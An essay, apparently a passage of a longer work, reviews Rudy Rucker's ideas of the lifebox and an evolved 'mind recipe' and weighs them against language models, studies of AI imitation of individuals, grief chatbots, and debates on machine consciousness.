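The lifebox has precursors. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush described the memex, a desk that would store a person's books and letters and let the owner link them into trails. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a dead hacker survives as a recording that answers questions and gives advice but can't develop. Rucker combined these ideas, had the box interview its owner, made grandchildren the audience, and saw that ordinary people would want one.

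Gordon Bell, an engineer at Microsoft, started MyLifeBits more than a decade after "Soft Death", so it doesn't threaten that claim. Rucker describes Bell's method as "just to save everything you type and photograph everything you see". Bell and his colleagues presented the project as a fulfilment of Bush's memex. It was mainly an archive for its owner to search, whereas a lifebox is meant to answer other people's questions. Bell's example also weakens Rucker's complaint, because it shows that people who start from the memex and cheap storage can arrive at something close to a lifebox without reading Rucker. A failure to mention him therefore isn't good evidence that anyone took the idea from him.

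### What language models changed

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, which lets it write fluent answers. Rucker saw at once that it might supply the part his lifebox was missing. He told Shirley that a lifebox needs a chatbot that assembles answers from searches, makes them read smoothly and remembers the conversation so far. "This is pretty much what ChatGPT is starting to do," he said, though he hadn't added such a chatbot to his own site.

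In the 2024 post, Rucker revised the design. He reprinted the description of the lifebox interviewing its owner, but changed "My idea is" to "My idea used to be". He now suggested training a neural network on everything the person has written or said, instead of using an interview. He now also wanted the result to "begin generating original material". He wrote, "We're not there yet, but it's a big step."

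By June 2026, Rucker had acknowledged in *The New AI * Bot Writers * What is Reality?* (2026), an interview with David Gill, that he "didn't initially understand the difficulty" of the software that turns stored memories into a simulated person. The software turned out to be too complicated for people to write. He had expected that programs would have to evolve it, but training on a vast amount of text produced it instead.

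Rucker also describes the lifebox in that interview as "something akin to the large language model thing". A lifebox of the 2005 kind can only repeat what its owner said, whereas a language model trained on the owner's words can answer questions the owner never considered. The model can also make up facts, such as a first car the owner never drove. Developers often reduce this problem by having the model search a collection of documents and write its answer from what it finds. This is close to the three-step method of 2016, except that a language model does the merging instead of rules of syntax. The links are now less important, because a model can identify which of a person's stories belong together.

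In 2010 Rucker wrote that his lifebox was "not going to write the next chapter of my novel for me". In January 2024, as he recounts in *ChatGPT Writing* (2024), he tried ChatGPT on his novel in progress. According to the 2026 interview, he gave it the first half of a chapter and asked it to finish the chapter in the style of Rudy Rucker. He assumed it could imitate his style, since he has put almost all his books online, partly in the hope that machines would do so. "More Rudy books, right?" he says. A program could write more Rudy books from his style alone, without any record of what had happened to him, which is what Ned's grandchildren wanted to know about Ned.

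### Testing the likeness

Three experiments have measured how well a language model can imitate a particular person. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's books and articles. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without choosing the best ones. Readers then tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

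This is evidence of only a narrow likeness. The model could often sound like Dennett on subjects he had written about for decades. The experiment didn't test whether its answers would be accurate about his life, or match his views on a new subject. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the result is a poor guide to what a model could do now.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer to Ned's situation in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking for their life stories and following up on their answers, much as the box in "Soft Death" does. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person would. It matched about 69% of the person's answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier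 answers. The study's headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

Most of that score could be predicted from a participant's general description. A model given only age, sex, race and politics scored about 71% on the same scale, and the two-hour interview added about fourteen points. The score therefore doesn't show that two hours of talk captures most of a person, but the added points are the best evidence so far that a lifebox interview picks up something individual.

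A larger test in 2025 was less encouraging. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues used a panel of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions about themselves. A language model used those answers to imitate each person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The imitations were about 75% accurate, the same as imitations based on demographics alone. The correlation between people's answers and those of their imitations was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

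Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because many people give similar answers. If most people rate a product three, four or five out of five, a model that always answers four will usually be within one point, but its answers won't distinguish one person from another. A lifebox has to make that distinction because Ned's grandchildren want Ned, not a typical man of his age. The detailed answers raised the correlation above what demographics alone achieved, so the imitations captured something personal, but not much. Five hundred survey answers also differ from a life story, and the study doesn't show how well a model would do with decades of someone's letters and diaries.

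All three experiments measure how closely an imitation resembles a person, not whether it *is* that person. A better score would only show a closer resemblance. Each participant was alive while a model imitated them, and nobody supposed there were then two of that person. In 2005 Rucker doubted that his lifebox would be him but left open whether far more powerful software might change that, and tests of resemblance can't settle whether it has.

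### Talking to the dead

Rucker expected that one of the most popular uses of lifeboxes would be to let the bereaved talk to dead relatives, and companies now sell chatbots for this. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots. Some had used a chatbot to simulate the person who had died, but they also used chatbots as listeners, friends and coaches for handling emotions. A study of ten people who had chosen to use chatbots can't show whether the practice helps mourners in general. But the variety of uses suggests that a chatbot can comfort someone without resembling the person they lost, so comfort is not a good measure of how well a lifebox works.

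## Could a machine be conscious and equal to a person?

In 2005, Rucker argued that a machine could in principle be conscious and equal to a person. If a brain is a deterministic computation, some program on a universal computer could do what it does. But he didn't expect anyone to have that program much before 2100, and he saw "no ironclad guarantee of success after then". He had to argue separately that the machine could be conscious, since a program might behave like a person without feeling anything.

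Rucker (1982) had earlier made a much quicker argument for machine consciousness in *Infinity and the Mind*. He divided a person into hardware (the body and brain), software (memories, skills and opinions) and consciousness. Hardware is replaceable and software changes all the time, so he thought consciousness could only be the bare feeling "I am", which everyone expresses in the same words. He concluded that consciousness is simply existence, and that "A rock is conscious." On this view everything is conscious, including a robot that nobody has programmed yet. In a new preface in 2005, he admitted that he had argued this "somewhat disingenuously", and replaced the argument with an account from neurology.

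### Consciousness in a computer game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that the brain builds consciousness in layers. In his theory, core consciousness arises when a brain represents objects, its own body, and how the objects are affecting that body. The brain also directs attention to one thing after another. As evidence, he pointed to patients with damage to part of the brain stem, who can move about and act but seem to have lost their sense of self.

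Rucker reasoned that if consciousness is a particular brain activity, it could be a computation. He therefore looked for each of Damasio's layers in the creatures that a computer game controls, such as the ghosts that chase Pac-Man.

| Level | In a person | In a game creature |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion | Being active in the world | Moving among walls, food and treasure in a virtual world |
| Seeing objects | Picking out separate things, including one's body | Reading a master list of everything in the game |
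| Movie-in-the-brain | A running model of the world | A routine that consults the list and chooses an action |
| Proto-self | An image of one's body that includes its sensations | A word in the code that means "this creature", and data that other creatures can't read |
| Feelings | Representing how things affect oneself | A score for each kind of thing, such as −3 for an enemy and +2 for food |
| Core consciousness | Continually forming feelings about a few things at a time | Changing the scores to suit the situation, and giving most weight to whatever is nearest |
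| Empathy | Representing other people's feelings | Guessing opponents' scores in order to predict their moves |

For example, a creature in poor health might lower its score for enemies, which Rucker counts as becoming more fearful.

By these definitions, a well-written game creature is conscious and has empathy. Rucker asks why this conclusion should "feel so utterly wrong". Perhaps the creature's lack of a body is the reason, but somebody could put the same program into a robot. Or perhaps it lacks the inner glow of experience, which philosophers call qualia. Rucker replies that if a robot would act the same with or without the glow, the glow may not be essential, and nobody can be sure that a robot doesn't have it. He suspects that people resist the conclusion because they want to be magical, and a magic trick loses its charm once someone explains it.

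Rucker takes more seriously a third objection, that game creatures are too simple. A brain has to work out what is in the world from light and sound, while a game creature reads this directly from the game's master list. Its routine could do almost nothing and still count as a movie-in-the-brain. Rucker admits that he is "just playing a language game" when he calls a Pac-Man ghost conscious. He wants to show only that there is no reason to rule out in advance a program with a mental life like a person's.

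The game supports that modest conclusion, but if a few lines of code can satisfy Damasio's levels, the levels can't be enough for consciousness, at least as Rucker states them. The brain-stem patients show that people need a working brain stem to be conscious, but they don't show that anything that represents its own reactions is conscious. The reply about the glow is also weak, because if a robot could feel pain, that would matter to the robot even if nobody else could tell.

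### The mind recipe

Rucker thought that people couldn't write the software for a human mind, because most of it is inborn and took evolution a very long time to produce. He proposed evolving it on computers instead, with a procedure he called the mind recipe:

1. Fill several "arenas" with programs, which he calls agents. Some are the best AI programs available and others are random. The simplest agents are neural nets, which are networks of simple units with adjustable connections, and larger agents use smaller ones as parts.
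2. In one arena, try to evolve a whole mind from the start. In the others, evolve specialists in tasks such as recognising objects or understanding speech, and regularly make the best ones available as parts elsewhere.
3. Test the agents, delete the worst, and replace them with altered copies and crossbreeds of the best. Repeat this many times.
4. Make the tests harder as the agents improve. They take automated lessons, including one in English, and answer quizzes about a library of books, photographs and films. Later they compete in a virtual world, first for resources, then by hunting each other, then by trading, and finally by exchanging ideas and entertainment.

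Nobody intervenes once the recipe is running, because no human tutor would have the patience to teach every agent and an unattended process gets faster as computers do. The process can be deterministic if the "random" choices come from a rule such as Wolfram's Rule 30. In a note to the first edition, Rucker points out that the recipe, plus a running time, would then be a short description of a mind equal to a human one. He used to believe that no such description could exist.

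The recipe also limits the size of each agent to stop it from passing the quizzes by storing all the answers. A small neural net can't memorise a large collection of pictures, so it has to find patterns in them. But Rucker bases his limit on the brain's memory and sets it at 10^18 bytes, which is far too high. A million books contain roughly 10^12 bytes of text, so an agent could store them all in a millionth of the space allowed and have plenty left for the quiz answers. Only the live contests would stop it from succeeding by memorisation.

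### How Rucker arrived at 2100

Rucker first estimates how fast a computer must run to match a brain. He multiplies four numbers:

- 10^11 neurons
- 10^3 computing elements in each neuron, mostly synapses
- 30 machine instructions to update each element
- 10^2 updates a second

Rucker estimates that a brain runs at 3 × 10^17 instructions a second, though he warns that every number in the calculation is debatable. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10^14, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil 2 × 10^16. Desktop computers of the early 2000s ran at about 10^9. Rucker assumes that they become a thousand times faster every fifteen years, so three such gains would bring them to the speed of a brain in about 2045.

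That machine would still need software. Rucker couldn't see how to estimate the running time of the mind recipe, so he estimated the computation needed to simulate human evolution instead. A million brains evolving for a million years make 10^12 brain-years. To simulate them in one year, a computer would need 10^12 × 3 × 10^17, or 3 × 10^29, instructions a second, which he rounds up to 10^30. This is 10^21 times the speed of his starting machine, or seven successive thousandfold gains. At fifteen years per gain, that takes 105 years, and his graph reaches the target in 2105. In the text he writes ninety-five years, apparently by mistake, and then rounds the date to 2100.

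The mistake matters much less than the guesswork in the estimate. Every factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by five years, so using Moravec's figure for the brain would bring it forward by about seventeen years. Rucker says spreading the work over a million networked machines would save thirty years. Other assumptions make the task look too easy. He allows a new generation every simulated year, but human children need much longer to learn to talk and reason. He also starts with brains that are already the size of ours.

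Rucker doubted that computers would keep speeding up for so long. If they did, by about 2500 a desktop machine could do as much computing in one second as the whole universe has done so far. But he also saw a way human-like machines might arrive sooner. Simple chemical rules shape much of a growing embryo, and if they shape much of the brain too, growing an artificial brain might be "radically easier" than he had supposed. The date of 2100 therefore applies only to one brute-force method.

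Rucker was also wary of the Singularity. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that once machines are as intelligent as people, it should be easy to give them more speed and memory. They could then design better machines, which would design better ones still. Rucker calls this analysis "sober and scientific", but says that belief in the Singularity has become something of a cult, and repeats a joke that it is "the Rapture for geeks". The joke is about the believers, not Vinge's argument. Rucker would find it hard to reject that argument, because he counts it as "a very big win" that his own recipe would run faster on faster machines.

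### Why nobody could prove that it had worked

Rucker argues that even if the recipe succeeds, we could never prove that the new mind is equal to ours or that it will stay reasonable. He got the idea from a remark by Gödel, who thought that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it, but that nobody could prove the equivalence.

The argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. If a robot, R, has exactly the same mathematical ability as human beings, R can't prove that R is consistent, so people can't either. But people trust their own mathematical intuition to be consistent. If they could prove that R was equivalent to it, they would know that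 R was consistent too. Since they can't prove that R is consistent, they can't prove the equivalence.

In 1982 Rucker imagined such a robot evolving on the Moon, among thousands that mined the ground and built copies of themselves. It could print out its program, but no human would understand it. He also thought nobody could name the program's code number in a lifetime. In 2002, talking with the philosophers Leon Horsten and Mark van Atten in Belgium, he realised that this was wrong, because someone could name the program in a few lines by giving the mind recipe. But knowing the recipe wouldn't help anyone understand the finished network, since it might have 100 trillion adjusted connections.

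The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later Roger Penrose, used the same theorem to argue that no machine could equal a person. They thought that anyone who spent time with a human-like machine would see that it was consistent, which the machine itself couldn't prove. Rucker accepts Hilary Putnam's 1960 reply that however long you watch a machine behave sensibly, you don't know that it will never contradict itself. The reply is sound, and it leaves both people and machines unable to prove the consistency of something equal to themselves.

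In another note, Rucker concludes that nobody can know in advance whether such a robot "may suddenly go berserk". This doesn't worry him much, because he thinks we are in "exactly the same situation" with other people. You can share an office with someone for fifteen years before they begin to say and do completely insane things.

The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. A mind can be inconsistent in the logician's sense without being mad, since most people hold some contradictory beliefs and remain reasonable. A perfectly consistent machine could still decide to kill someone. People trust each other without proof, relying on long experience of other human beings, who have similar brains and upbringings. That experience would be a poor guide to a mind that had evolved by hunting its rivals in a virtual world, so we would have less reason to trust the machine than to trust each other.

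### Nick Herbert's quantum mind

Rucker argues that a mind could be a computation, but he admits that looking inward makes him doubt it. His friend Nick Herbert, a physicist, had suggested that the mind is a quantum system. Left alone, such a system changes smoothly through superposed states, which are blends of several definite states. When someone measures it, it jumps at random into one of the definite states. Herbert thinks people can notice both kinds of change in themselves. Being alert without thinking about anything in particular is like the smooth change, and settling on an opinion is like the jump.

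Rucker likes this because a question seems to force the mind into one of the answers it allows. In his novel *Frek and the Elixir* (2004), villains drain a boy of his personality by making him answer survey questions. Rucker also recalls watching smoke from a Paris chimney in 2002 and feeling that he had merged with it.

These comparisons are appealing but poor evidence, and Herbert concedes that the resemblance "could be utterly deceptive". Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed that tiny tubes inside neurons carry out quantum computations, but most scientists think the brain is too warm for the necessary states to last. Rucker hopes that error correction might protect them. He points out that even then, machines could have quantum minds too, since every physical object obeys quantum mechanics. An ordinary computer can also simulate the smooth changes, though perhaps very slowly. Only the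 random jumps would therefore keep a quantum mind from being a computation, and universal automatism has to explain those anyway.

At the end of the chapter he still feels that "something's missing, some breath of human life". He prints a birthday poem in which his wife, Sylvia, urged him to stop philosophising and pay attention to her. He says a robot might write a poem like that someday, "But not anytime soon."

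### The forecasts in 2026

He was wrong about the poem. Elsewhere in the book he doubts that electronic creativity will be feasible within a hundred years, but language models were writing verse and fiction less than twenty years later. By late 2026, AI had also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations.

Rucker was wrong mainly because he thought developers would have to repeat the work of evolution. Instead, they trained neural nets on human writing, which made use of what evolution and culture had already produced. His recipe did include neural nets, a library of human books, and the idea that a network too small to memorise its material has to find patterns in it. But training usually adjusts the connections of a single network rather than breeding a population of them.

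When John Shirley asked Rucker which of his predictions had come true, Rucker began with one about the only way to produce really powerful AI. He deserves part of the credit for that prediction. In a December 2023 conversation with the programmer John Walker, he said that even in the 1980s "we knew" that writing a human-like program was in one sense beyond us. Nobody did write such a program line by line. The forum post *Rudy Rucker and John Walker on Artificial Intelligence in the Roaring Twenties* says the two men wanted to understand how merely choosing a probable next word could work so well.

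Rucker's forecast was no bolder in 2018, thirteen years after his book. In *Episode 76* of the podcast *Voices in AI*, Reese asked him when machines would have general intelligence. Rucker thought it would probably come from neural nets, which was a good guess about the method, but he was inclined to say it would take a hundred years. He also thought computers might eventually consist of living tissue, in which case using them would be almost like keeping slaves.

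Whether today's models are equal to people depends on the test. Rucker told Reese that a program that can convince you it's a person is "pretty close to being intelligent", and language models do well by that standard. In 2005 he also wanted to put the finished mind into a robot body and have it move around fairly naturally after a few weeks. We can't tell from a model's skill with words whether it could do that.

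### Is everything conscious?

It also doesn't settle whether a model is conscious. Rucker has since moved away from Damasio's account of consciousness and back towards the view that even a rock is conscious. In *Life is a Gnarly Computation*, a talk given in Kyoto two years after the book, Rucker (2007) argued for hylozoism, the doctrine that every object is alive and conscious. He defined life as gnarly computation plus memory. Even a motionless rock has the computation, because its atoms behave like balls joined by vibrating springs. Memory is harder to find in a fluttering flag, which seems to keep no record of its earlier movements. Rucker answers that a "One Mind" already remembers for every object, but he gives no evidence for this.

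Rucker extends this view to robots in *Can Robots See God?*, an essay for the website Edge. He says that in the 1970s he believed no program could fully emulate a mind, and that he changed his view about three decades later, after becoming a computer scientist. But he had already written in 1982 that "Machines can be as good as men!" In the essay he decides that consciousness "probably isn't that big a deal", because even two facing mirrors show an endless kind of self-awareness. The mirrors are a bad example, since they only bounce light back and forth and neither represents itself. He adds that any physical object must be capable of enlightenment, so robots can see God.

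Reese asked whether an iPhone feels pain when you drop it. Rucker said not necessarily, because people have a more complicated system running inside them. Reese then asked why it's acceptable to take a jackhammer to a rock but not to a person. Rucker replied that the rock doesn't care, and that people look after each other out of love and kinship, not because they are conscious. These answers are sensible, but they make hylozoism nearly useless for judging machines. If a rock can be conscious without feeling pain or caring what happens to it, then establishing that a machine is conscious doesn't show whether it can feel pain or care, which is what we need to know.

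Rucker doesn't claim to have a finished theory. In Turing Church's *Q/A with Rudy Rucker*, the writer Giulio Prisco quotes him as saying free will is an illusion and "Fate is more like it", which is blunter than anything in his 2005 discussion. Rucker also finds comfort in looking at the night sky and imagining Sylvia, his parents and his dead friends smiling down at him, and adds, "I have no idea what's going on, and I never will."

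Experts haven't settled the matter either. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Michael Pollan Says AI Isn't Conscious* contrasts Pollan, who recently wrote a book on consciousness, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was fairly confident that AI already showed signs of sentience. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said he can't be sure that its chatbot isn't conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that nobody knows, and that consciousness in near-term AI might be impossible but isn't *obviously* impossible.

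This is close to what Rucker concluded from his game creatures. Unlike a Pac-Man ghost, though, a language model can fluently describe an inner life. It learned to do so from text by people who have one, so its descriptions are only weak evidence that it has one too.
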